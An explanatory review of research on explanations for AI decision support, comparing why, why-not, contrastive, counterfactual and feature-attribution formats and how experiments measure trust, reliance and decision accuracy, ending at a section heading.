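# Do explanations of AI decisions improve user trust and decision quality? Evidence on why, why-not and counterfactual explanations

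## What kinds of explanation are compared, and how are trust and decision quality measured?

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision to a person, who then makes the final choice. A bank's system may recommend that a loan officer refuse an application, and a hospital's may propose a diagnosis to a doctor. Many of these systems use machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data and are often too complicated for anyone to read. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to give people reasons for these models' recommendations.

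Explaining AI decisions is a practice older than the machine-learning boom. The computer scientist Tim Miller noted in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) that users of MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system that worked from hand-written rules, could ask it "Why didn't you do X?" In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he described the running hypothesis of newer work as the idea that people who can see how a system works will understand it and therefore trust it. Many researchers also expect better decisions to follow, but understanding and trust don't guarantee them. A loan officer may understand a model, trust it completely and still approve the wrong loans.

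In most experiments on this question, participants work through a series of cases with advice from an AI. Some see an explanation with the advice, others see only the advice (the advice-only condition), and the researchers compare the two groups' decisions. The meaning of a result depends on which kind of explanation the participants saw and on what the researchers counted as success.

### One loan application, explained in several ways

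Take an invented lender whose model computes a score, with money in thousands:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.5 × missed payments − 0.5

The model recommends approval at a score of 0 or more and refusal below that. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and one missed payment scores 2.0 − 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, so the model recommends refusal. This example is simpler than most real models so that readers can check every explanation against the arithmetic.

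A **why explanation** states the factors or rules that produced the outcome. For this applicant, it could be "Your application was refused because your debt, your missed payment and the fixed deduction take away more points than your income adds."

**Feature attribution** gives each input a score for how far it pushed the model towards its prediction, relative to a point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and no missed payments, and so scores +1.0. The refused applicant scores 2.0 points lower, and the attributions divide up that gap: −0.5 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.5 for the missed payment. The attributions depend on the comparison chosen. If the average applicant also earned 40, income would get an attribution of zero, even though the model and the refused applicant were the same. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce scores of this kind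 for models too complex to work through by hand, and users usually see them as a bar chart or as highlighted words or image regions.

A **why-not explanation** states which conditions for the outcome the person expected were not met. For example, approval requires the points from income to cover all the deductions, but here income brings 2.0 points and the deductions total 3.0.

A **counterfactual explanation** gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's prediction. A program can find one by altering the inputs until the prediction changes. With a debt of 10 instead of 20, or an income of 60, the applicant would have scored 0 and the model would have recommended approval. Removing the missed payment would not have been enough, since the score would still be −0.5. Feature attribution, however, gives income and the missed payment the same −0.5, because it describes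 how the applicant compares with the average, while a counterfactual describes the distance to the approval line. A person who confuses the two will draw wrong conclusions about what to do next. Not every counterfactual is useful advice, and *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a common demand that the proposed change be one the person could realistically make. Halving a debt may be possible within a year or two, but few people can raise their income by half.

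An **example-based explanation** shows similar past cases that support or illustrate the prediction. The loan officer might see an earlier applicant with an income of 42, a debt of 21 and one missed payment, whom the lender also refused. The case comes without a stated reason, so the officer has to work out what the two applicants have in common and whether those similarities matter.

### Fact and foil

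Another format, the **contrastive explanation**, is based on research into how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, so he surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first finding he listed was that explanations are contrastive. People usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", even when they only ask "Why P?". The philosopher Peter Lipton calls P the *fact*, the outcome that occurred, and Q the *foil*, the alternative with which the person compares it.

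People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, which means they had another outcome in mind. The explainer can use this other outcome, called the foil, to identify the gap in the questioner's knowledge. What counts as a good answer also depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door shut, but it is useless if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

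A known foil also makes the answer shorter. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, and leaves out everything the two histories share. Miller gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. A full explanation would mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" already knows that it is a bird, and needs to hear only about the features that differ, such as the magpie's white colouring.

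Philosophers have disputed this. Dennis Temple held that "Why P rather than Q?" is only an ordinary why-question about a compound fact, "Why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the compound question demands much more, complete explanations of both P and not-Q, when the questioner wanted only the difference. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber accept that surprise leads to contrastive questions but deny that every question has a hidden foil, because someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal chain. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben thinks older theories of explanation can deal with contrasts without a special account.

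Designers of AI advice do not need to settle this question. They need only the weaker claim, which all sides could accept, that a person who expected approval and sees a refusal will often want to know what made the difference. The larger gap in the argument is that Miller's sources cover only what people ask for and find natural. An explanation can suit the way people think without improving their decisions, so experiments are needed to show whether it does.

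In practice, the system also usually does not know the foil. If it assumes the bare negation ("why refusal rather than not refusal?"), it has to give the full list of causes again. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict what a typical person would have chosen and used that prediction as the foil. They call the usual explanation, which justifies the AI's choice without reference to any alternative, "unilateral".

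### Why contrastive and counterfactual explanations get confused

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same inputs, while a counterfactual explanation describes how different inputs would have changed the outcome. Suppose an AI recommends treatment P for a patient with symptoms X, Y and Z, and the doctor had expected treatment Q. A contrastive explanation would be that both treatments relieve X and Y but only P relieves Z. A counterfactual explanation would be that the AI would have recommended Q for a patient without symptom Z.

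Contrastive (why-not) and counterfactual explanations differ less when a decision has only two possible outcomes, as Buçinca and colleagues point out. The only alternative to refusing a loan is approving it, so "the debt is 20, and approval would have taken 10" is both kinds of explanation. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) presents a formal system in which every contrastive explanation is also a counterfactual one, and the two coincide when the explanation cites a single feature. Many experiments use decisions with two outcomes, so it is hard to tell which format a given result supports.

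Past cases can also supply a contrast. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q never happened, from "Why P but Q?", where both happened, in different situations. Suppose the lender approved another applicant with an income of 40, one missed payment and a debt of 10. The refused applicant may then ask why the lender refused one of them but approved the other, and the answer is the debt. *Why this and not that?* (2025) turns questions of this form into a logical problem. Its example is two people with similar backgrounds but different credit ratings, and the program has to find a minimal difference that separates them.

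Labels are therefore a poor guide to what participants saw. Felix Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles and found only a small average gain over advice alone. Haag groups why-not answers with why answers under feature attribution, so the comparison between formats cannot show whether why-not answers work differently. Haag also classes as counterfactual some explanations that list changes that would *not* alter the prediction. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, makes counterfactuals a subtype of contrastive explanation, alongside "even if" statements (even if the applicant had missed no payment, the model would still have recommended refusal). *Alterfactual Explanations* objects to treating contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing, but presents counterfactuals as the natural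 answer to "Why not?". Two experiments on "contrastive explanations" may have shown participants quite different things, so comparing their results requires checking what appeared on screen.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person's final decision follows the AI's advice. People may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or overrule one they trust because they are confident in their own judgement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

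*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) compared participants' answers on a trust scale with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The two correlated at r = 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to report less willingness to rely on the system, while those who used its explanations tended to report more. A designer who relied on the questionnaire alone would therefore favour designs that steer people away from the evidence.

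Miller had seen the danger. An explainer who wants to create trust, he observed, may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. So a rise in trust scores is ambiguous until someone checks whether the trust was deserved, which means sorting people's behaviour by whether the advice was right:

- *Overreliance* is following the AI's advice when it is wrong.
- *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI's advice when it is right.
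- *Appropriate reliance*, also called calibrated reliance, is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Studies of appropriate reliance do not all report the same measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Eight reported the *agreement fraction*, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. This is weak evidence of reliance by itself, because a participant who was good at the task would agree with a good AI most of the time without ever looking at its advice.

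To separate influence from coincidence, 20 of the 22 experiments used a procedure in two steps. Participants decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what can happen when exactly one of the two, person or AI, is right at first. If the person is right and the AI wrong, the person either holds firm or gives way. If the person is wrong and the AI right, the person either switches or stays with the mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two ratios that researchers commonly compute from these outcomes:

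- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice right
- relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the advice wrong

The two-step method excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. This exclusion affects comparisons of rates across studies. Suppose an officer wrongly decides on refusal, sees the AI wrongly recommend refusal, and refuses. The older method counts this as overreliance, while the two-step method doesn't count it as reliance at all.

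Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with this procedure. People may stick to their first answer because they have already given it, and many real decisions include no independent first answer because the recommendation is already in the file when the officer opens it. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore study a one-step procedure, in which people see the case and the advice together.

### From reliance to accuracy

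Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. For a choice between two options it follows from three numbers. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and b the share of its wrong advice that the person accepts. A final decision is correct if the person accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, so

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Overreliance is b, and underreliance is 1 − a. Schoeffer and colleagues build their framework on the same division of correct decisions.

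Suppose an AI with p = 0.8 advises on 100 loan applications, so its advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20. A loan officer working alone would get 70 right. The table shows three invented outcomes for the officer working with the AI's help.

| What the officer sees | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only (a = 0.8, b = 0.5) | 64 | 10 | 64 + 10 = 74 |
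| Advice and a persuasive explanation (a = 0.9, b = 0.8) | 72 | 16 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Advice and a discriminating explanation (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) | 72 | 6 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

The persuasive explanation makes the officer more willing to accept all advice, right or wrong. Accuracy rises from 74% to 76%, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would report a success. Yet the officer now accepts 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 10. Accuracy still rises because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. Each percentage point added to a, the share of right advice accepted, gains 0.8 of a correct decision per hundred, while each point added to b, the share of wrong advice accepted, loses only 0.2. Even someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and accepts a share r of both, scores 0.2 + 0.6r with this AI and so improves by agreeing more often.

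Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure that captures this. It places a person's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst and 1 the best accuracy possible given the number of recommendations they accepted. The officer scores 0.50 with advice only, 0.33 with the persuasive explanation and 0.70 with the discriminating one. By this measure, the quality of the officer's reliance fell with the persuasive explanation even though accuracy rose.

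*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found something like the persuasive pattern in a real experiment. Participants whose explanations included examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw only feature-based explanations. They were also worse than participants without explanations at keeping their own right answers when the advice was wrong, with relative self-reliance lower by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent (95% confidence interval).

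A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), shows a milder version of this pattern. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so b in the formula stayed at about 0.6. The effect of explanations on acceptance also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped participants spot errors.

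### Beating both the person and the AI

*Complementary performance* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Of the officer's three results, only the 86 qualifies. With advice only, or with the persuasive explanation, the officer does better than the 70 they would manage alone but worse than the AI's 80, so the bank would have made more correct decisions by always following the AI.

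To beat the AI, a person must overrule more of its wrong recommendations than its right ones. This is difficult when the AI is good, because few of its recommendations are wrong. If the officer accepts 90% of the 80 correct recommendations, they reject 8 of them, and must also reject more than 8 of the 20 wrong ones to do better than the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations will certainly do worse than the AI alone. In a short test, a person can also beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right in seven of ten cases, a person who accepts seven recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it.

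Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection to the usual measures. Appropriate reliance, as most researchers define it, can be judged only in hindsight. Suppose the officer knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time. The sensible policy is to accept every recommendation. In 100 cases, the officer then accepts all 20 wrong recommendations, and the usual measure records total overreliance, though the officer did the best anyone could with that information.

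Guo and colleagues compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct how often they follow it, but to choose which recommendations to reject, they need information about the individual case, which an explanation might provide.

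The accuracy formula itself holds only for choices between two options. When the AI wrongly recommends refusing a loan, an officer who rejects the advice approves the loan and is right automatically. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among many. The second term of the formula then needs another factor, c, for the share of those rejections that end in the correct answer:

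accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)·c

With c = 0.5, the discriminating explanation in the table would lead to 72 + 7 = 79 correct decisions instead of 86. The AI alone would get 80.

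## Do why and why-not explanations help people understand a system, and does that improve their decisions?

Researchers often test whether people understand a system by having them watch it handle some cases and then predict how it would handle new ones. Participants don't have to take its advice or make any decisions of their own.

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) was an early study that tested whether explanations help people understand a system. Context-aware systems act on what their sensors detect, often without telling the user why. The study split 211 online participants between two experiments. Each participant went through 24 learning examples, which showed the system's inputs and its output. Some people saw only the examples, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation (why, why-not,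 how-to or what-if). The researchers then took the explanations away and tested what people had learned.

### Four answers from one decision tree

The system was a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. It had three inputs. In the first experiment, the researchers presented it as a wearable device that used body temperature, heart rate and pace to judge whether the wearer was exercising. A tree for that job could have these four paths (the thresholds are invented):

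1. Heart rate of 100 or less: not exercising.
2. Heart rate above 100 and pace above 4 km/h: exercising.
3. Heart rate above 100, pace of 4 km/h or less, body temperature above 37.5°C: exercising.
4. Heart rate above 100, pace of 4 km/h or less, body temperature of 37.5°C or less: not exercising.

Path 3 lets the device recognise someone on a stationary bicycle, who works hard but stays in place. For a wearer with a heart rate of 120, a pace of 2 and a temperature of 37.0, the device follows path 4 and outputs "not exercising".

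A program answers "why?" by reporting the conditions on the path the device followed, which are a heart rate above 100, a pace of no more than 4 and a temperature of no more than 37.5. The high heart rate counts in favour of exercise, but the answer includes it because it is on the path. The program answers "why not exercising?" by finding the paths that end in "exercising" and reporting what this wearer lacked, which was a pace above 4 or a temperature above 37.5.

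A how-to answer gives the conditions for an output, whatever the wearer's readings. Here, "exercising" requires a heart rate above 100 and either a pace above 4 or a temperature above 37.5. For a what-if answer, the user supplies hypothetical readings and the program reports the output they would produce. If the same wearer had a pace of 6, the output would be "exercising", but the user would not learn which rule produced it.

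### What people learned from the explanations

Experiment 1, with 53 participants, used a story about exercise. People already know that exercise raises the heart rate, so they could answer some questions correctly without learning anything from the explanations. To avoid this, the researchers used abstract inputs in Experiment 2, with 158 participants, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

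| Explanation during learning (Experiment 2) | Correct answers in the test | Average rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 80.0% | 3.26 |
| Why-not | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| None | 61.7% | 2.46 |

The people without explanations saw the same number of examples, so 61.7% is roughly what participants could work out from the system's behaviour alone. Giving people why explanations raised this by 18.3 percentage points, and giving them why-not explanations raised it by 12.5.

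The other two formats helped much less. How-to explanations helped participants recognise only the type of rule. For example, a participant might realise that the system compared an input with a threshold, but not know what the threshold was. What-if explanations were no better than no explanation on any measure. A likely reason is that a what-if answer gives another example of inputs and an output without stating the rule, and participants already had 24 examples.

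Missing information can't explain why people learned less from why-not explanations than from why explanations, because the two formats are logically equivalent. When a system has only two outputs, anyone who knows all the conditions for "exercising" also knows when it will output "not exercising". In the invented example, the why-not answer lists two unmet conditions joined by "or", a pace above 4 or a temperature above 37.5. The why answer gives the opposite of each, joined by "and". Denying "A or B" is the same as asserting "not A and not B" (one of De Morgan's laws of logic).

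The why-not answer takes more work to use, however, because the reader has to reverse both conditions and change the "or" to "and" to get a rule for "not exercising". Lim and colleagues thought that participants had trouble with the negative wording and tended to learn only one of the system's two rules. A person who learned only the pace rule in the invented tree would be right about runners and wrong about the stationary cyclist. Such partial knowledge fits the paper's overall conclusion that why-not explanations led to lower understanding but adequate performance.

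The trust ratings followed the same order as the test scores, but only the why group differed significantly from the group without explanations. Why-not explanations may still affect trust, because the five conditions averaged only about 32 people each (158 in total), and a study of this size can easily miss a real difference of half a point.

A more serious limit is that nobody in the study made a decision with the system's help. The tests measured how well participants had learned its rules. Because the inputs were abstract, participants also could not judge whether the system's outputs were good. The study could not show whether their higher trust was deserved.

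The explanations could also be exact and complete, because a small decision tree contains explicit rules that a program can state. Explanations of larger models are often approximations, and people who learn an approximation thoroughly may still mispredict what the model will do.

### When people ask "why not?"

Lim and colleagues added that real users ask "why not?" when a system surprises them. Participants in Experiment 2 had little opportunity to be surprised, because the abstract inputs that removed the problem of prior knowledge also removed any expectations an output could have contradicted. In Miller's account of contrastive questions, they had no foil in mind, so they had no reason to ask the question that the why-not explanations answered. The 5.8-point gap between why and why-not explanations is therefore weak evidence about a loan officer who expected an approval and sees a refusal.

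In a separate paper from the same year, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey gave people scenarios about four applications and found that their demand for information depended on the circumstances, including whether the application had behaved appropriately. This is an argument for letting users choose which question to ask. Designers who can't offer that choice have to guess the foil, the alternative the user has in mind, as Buçinca and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments by using a model to predict a typical person's choice.

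Later research has not settled how why and why-not explanations compare. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 107 experimental papers, describes the evidence on why-not explanations as scarce. It cites a 2021 study by Wilkinson and colleagues, which found that people preferred why explanations to why-not explanations as justifications for advice. This agrees with the 2009 result, but preference is a much weaker measure of understanding than a test of what people have learned.

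### Predicting the AI compared with deciding with its help

Researchers now call a test in which people predict the AI's output a proxy task, because it stands in for the decisions they care about. Proxy tasks are cheaper to run than realistic decisions, and many researchers assume that explanations that do well on one will do well on the other. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by running both kinds of task with the same images and nearly the same explanations. They also checked whether people's ratings of an AI predict how well those people perform with it.

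The study used 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time, and the researchers placed its six errors at the same points in the sequence for every participant. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar. The other kind was a simple why explanation that listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

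In the proxy task, 183 participants learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 different participants judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation (the advice-only condition) and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations. All participants were US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

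| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People in the proxy task trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging fat content. But people who actually had to judge fat content trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have picked the explanation that users of the real system liked less.

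But the explanation they liked less protected them better from the AI's mistakes. Participants followed 37% of the wrong recommendations when shown similar plates and 52% when shown ingredient lists. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that is fairly easy to see when four pictures of fries appear next to a picture of churros.

This difference did not appear in the proxy task, where participants predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, including when the explanation was wrong (40% and 41% correct). It was not visible in overall accuracy on the decision task either. The AI was right three times out of four, so the figures in the table imply about 74% correct decisions with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. The gain on wrong advice largely disappears in the average because only a quarter of the advice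 was wrong, and people did slightly worse with similar plates when the advice was right.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the results on performance conflict less than the results on trust. The proxy task failed to show a difference in performance, but it did not favor the wrong explanation. Besides answering a different question, only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so they could see when the AI's reasoning had gone wrong. This may explain some of the reversal in trust.

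### Did the explanations improve decisions?

In this experiment, explanations modestly improved both decisions and rated understanding. Participants without an AI were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Those who saw only the AI's recommendation were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Rated understanding rose only slightly, from 3.67 to 3.84 on a five-point scale.

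Participants felt that they understood the AI about equally well with both kinds of explanation, yet they caught many more errors with one of them. Their feeling of understanding therefore did not indicate how well they could spot a mistake, and the results do not show that better understanding produced the better decisions. The explanations raised participants' scores to just under the AI's own 75%, which they could have matched by accepting every recommendation.

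The 6-point gain over advice alone is also less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. The advice-only group had 19 people, and the reported statistics imply that the test treated the 2,016 answers from 84 participants as separate observations, although answers from the same person tend to be similar. The comparison between the two explanations is stronger because the same 65 people saw both. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues repeated both online experiments with an almost identical design and found the same main results.

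### Why proxy tasks can mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues think the reason is effort. A person who has to predict the AI has little choice but to study its explanation, while a person judging a plate of food can look at the recommendation and skip the explanation. Participants in the proxy task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the pictures. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided that effort by accepting the recommendation, and may even have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

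A small follow-up study supports this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the proxy task had. The researchers believe that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for evaluating software, changes the behaviour it is meant to study.

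The comments also show that people can trust an explanation for poor reasons. One participant said of the pictures of similar plates, "I knew that it had data backing it up". But the existence of similar pictures is not evidence that the AI has recognised the food correctly. Many participants said the pictures made errors easier to identify, but then accepted wrong recommendations that came with them. Some had not noticed that the main picture showed different food from the other four.

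*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports two studies of AI decision support in which many participants spent very little time on the explanations. They often did not consider the content in detail, especially when the AI agreed with them. This saves time when the person and the AI are both right, but when they have made the same mistake, the explanation may be the only warning, and the person has little reason to read it.

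Evidence from image recognition suggests that the gap between proxy tasks and decisions extends beyond decisions about food. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The maps helped less often in studies where people worked on the image itself with the AI's help than in studies where they had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output or detecting its biases. The choice of explanation method mattered surprisingly little.

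Saliency maps also helped in different cases depending on the task. When people were judging the AI, the maps usually helped only where its prediction was wrong, but when people were working on the image, the maps usually helped only where the prediction was right. So a saliency map that helps a developer find a model's faults may not protect a user from them. Müller set no minimum standard of quality for the studies, so the review is a better guide to broad patterns than to the size of any effect. Müller also points out that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the AI relied on, but not how it interpreted them. A user may see that the AI relied on the right part of an X-ray and still not know whether it interpreted that part correctly.

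People who can predict a model well may still fail to notice its mistakes. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which a large amount of information made it harder for participants to spot a model's errors, even when they could simulate its behaviour. People need to know a model's rules to predict it, but to correct it they must also know something about the case that the rules leave out, and notice that it matters.

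### Do explanations raise trust?

In the food experiment, average trust was higher with explanations (3.56) than with advice alone (3.17). Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and also found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it.

Atf and Lewis concluded that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor. Their result is a correlation, so we can't conclude from it that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may be more inclined to describe it as understandable.

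Studies disagree about the effects of explanations. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when highlighted image regions helped people with complex visual tasks. Others found no gain in trust, or found that explanations slowed people down or added to their mental load, especially when several types appeared together.

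Part of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes growing criticism of self-report scales as unreliable, open to bias and easy to misread. The food experiment measured trust by agreement with a single sentence, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Someone could agree because the AI is usually right or because it seems better at the job than they are, and these two reasons would justify treating its advice differently.

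Even better questionnaires wouldn't measure whether the trust was deserved. A good explanation ought to raise trust in a reliable system and lower it in an unreliable one. In some of the experiments in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it, especially when the AI's accuracy was low or moderate. When results are averaged, those reductions count against explanations, although they may be what users needed. If explanations worked perfectly and half the systems studied were unreliable, the average effect on trust could be close to zero.

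According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Sargent and colleagues pooled 89 experiments on transparency, which includes explanations and other ways of showing users how an automated system works. Transparency increased trust and improved speed and error rates, but it may also have made people rely too much on the system when it was wrong.

An explanation can raise trust by hiding a model's flaws, so choosing explanations by their trust scores can favor misleading ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) in which participants saw either a truthful explanation that revealed a model's bias or a misleading one that concealed it. Participants trusted the same model almost ten times more with the misleading explanation.

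## Do counterfactual explanations work better than feature attributions?

Experiments comparing counterfactual explanations with feature attribution have had mixed results. Feature attribution helped people more in one large experiment, but in a small clinical study, counterfactuals did less harm when the AI was wrong. In a 2025 experiment on house prices, neither format in its usual form clearly beat the AI's advice alone. One likely reason for the mixed results is that researchers proposed counterfactuals for people who want to change a decision, while most experiments test them on people who have to judge one.

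### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out a way to compute counterfactuals for common kinds of machine-learning model. Let x be the case the model has judged and x′ a changed version of it. The program looks for the changed case that is closest to the original and gets the other outcome:

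minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here f is the model, y′ is the outcome the person wanted, and d measures the distance between two cases. For the refused loan applicant, x′ could be the same person with a smaller debt.

In practice the program solves a softer version of the problem:

minimise λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the wanted outcome, and the second penalizes moving far from the original case. When λ is small, the program hardly changes the case and misses the target, so it raises λ and solves the problem again until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other solutions are also useful, because someone who can't reduce their debt may be able to raise their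 income.

Finding a counterfactual involves almost the same calculation as training a model. During training, the program adjusts the model's weights and holds the data fixed, and to find a counterfactual it does the reverse. Software that can train a model can therefore usually find counterfactuals for it, and nobody has to describe the model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues thought this mattered because few people could follow such a description of a large network, and because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

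They also criticised methods such as LIME, which explain a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's predictions for similar cases. These approximations could give widely varying estimates of an input's importance, even when the model had only one input. A counterfactual makes a narrower claim, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the changed case.

### Why the choice of distance matters

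The "closest" case depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One white student had a below-average prediction, and three distance functions gave these answers:

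| Distance function | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's real record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled | 2.7 | 34.9 |

No student can have a grade average of 8.4. The program proposed it because the unscaled distance counts a one-point change in grade average and a one-point change in exam score equally, although grade averages vary by a few points and exam scores by tens of points. Scaling each difference by how much that input normally varies removes the problem.

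Absolute differences also lead to simpler explanations. With squared differences, changing one input by 10 costs 100, while changing two inputs by 5 each costs only 25 + 25 = 50, so the program tends to spread a change over many inputs. With absolute differences both options cost 10, and the program can put the whole change into whichever input moves the prediction most for its cost. Wachter and colleagues recommended this version:

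d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a value of input k and that input's median. With this distance measure, the program did not change the grade average for any of the five students in the example. It changed only exam scores and, for some students, race.

### Fixed attributes and impossible cases

The dataset coded race as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. The program at first treated race as an ordinary number and proposed meaningless values such as −0.3. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. For one black student, this counterfactual changed the exam score from 28.0 to 33.5 and race from black to white.

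A counterfactual that changes a student's race is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the model's prediction depended on race, which the student could use to contest a decision. If a designer prevents the program from changing race, the student gets a target they can work towards but loses the evidence of possible discrimination. The right constraints therefore depend on what the person wants to do with the explanation.

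A counterfactual can leave race unchanged even if race affected the prediction. The counterfactuals for the white students never changed their race, although the same model produced their predictions. There are usually many ways to reverse a decision, and a single counterfactual describes only one.

The changed case should also be one that could exist. The basic method treats inputs as independent, so it may propose a much higher income in the same job. The problem is worse with images, because the smallest change that makes a model relabel a photograph is often a scatter of pixel changes that nobody can see. Researchers who study attacks on image models look for such changes, which they call adversarial perturbations. A counterfactual like this would describe the model accurately without explaining anything to a person.

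### Changing a decision and judging one

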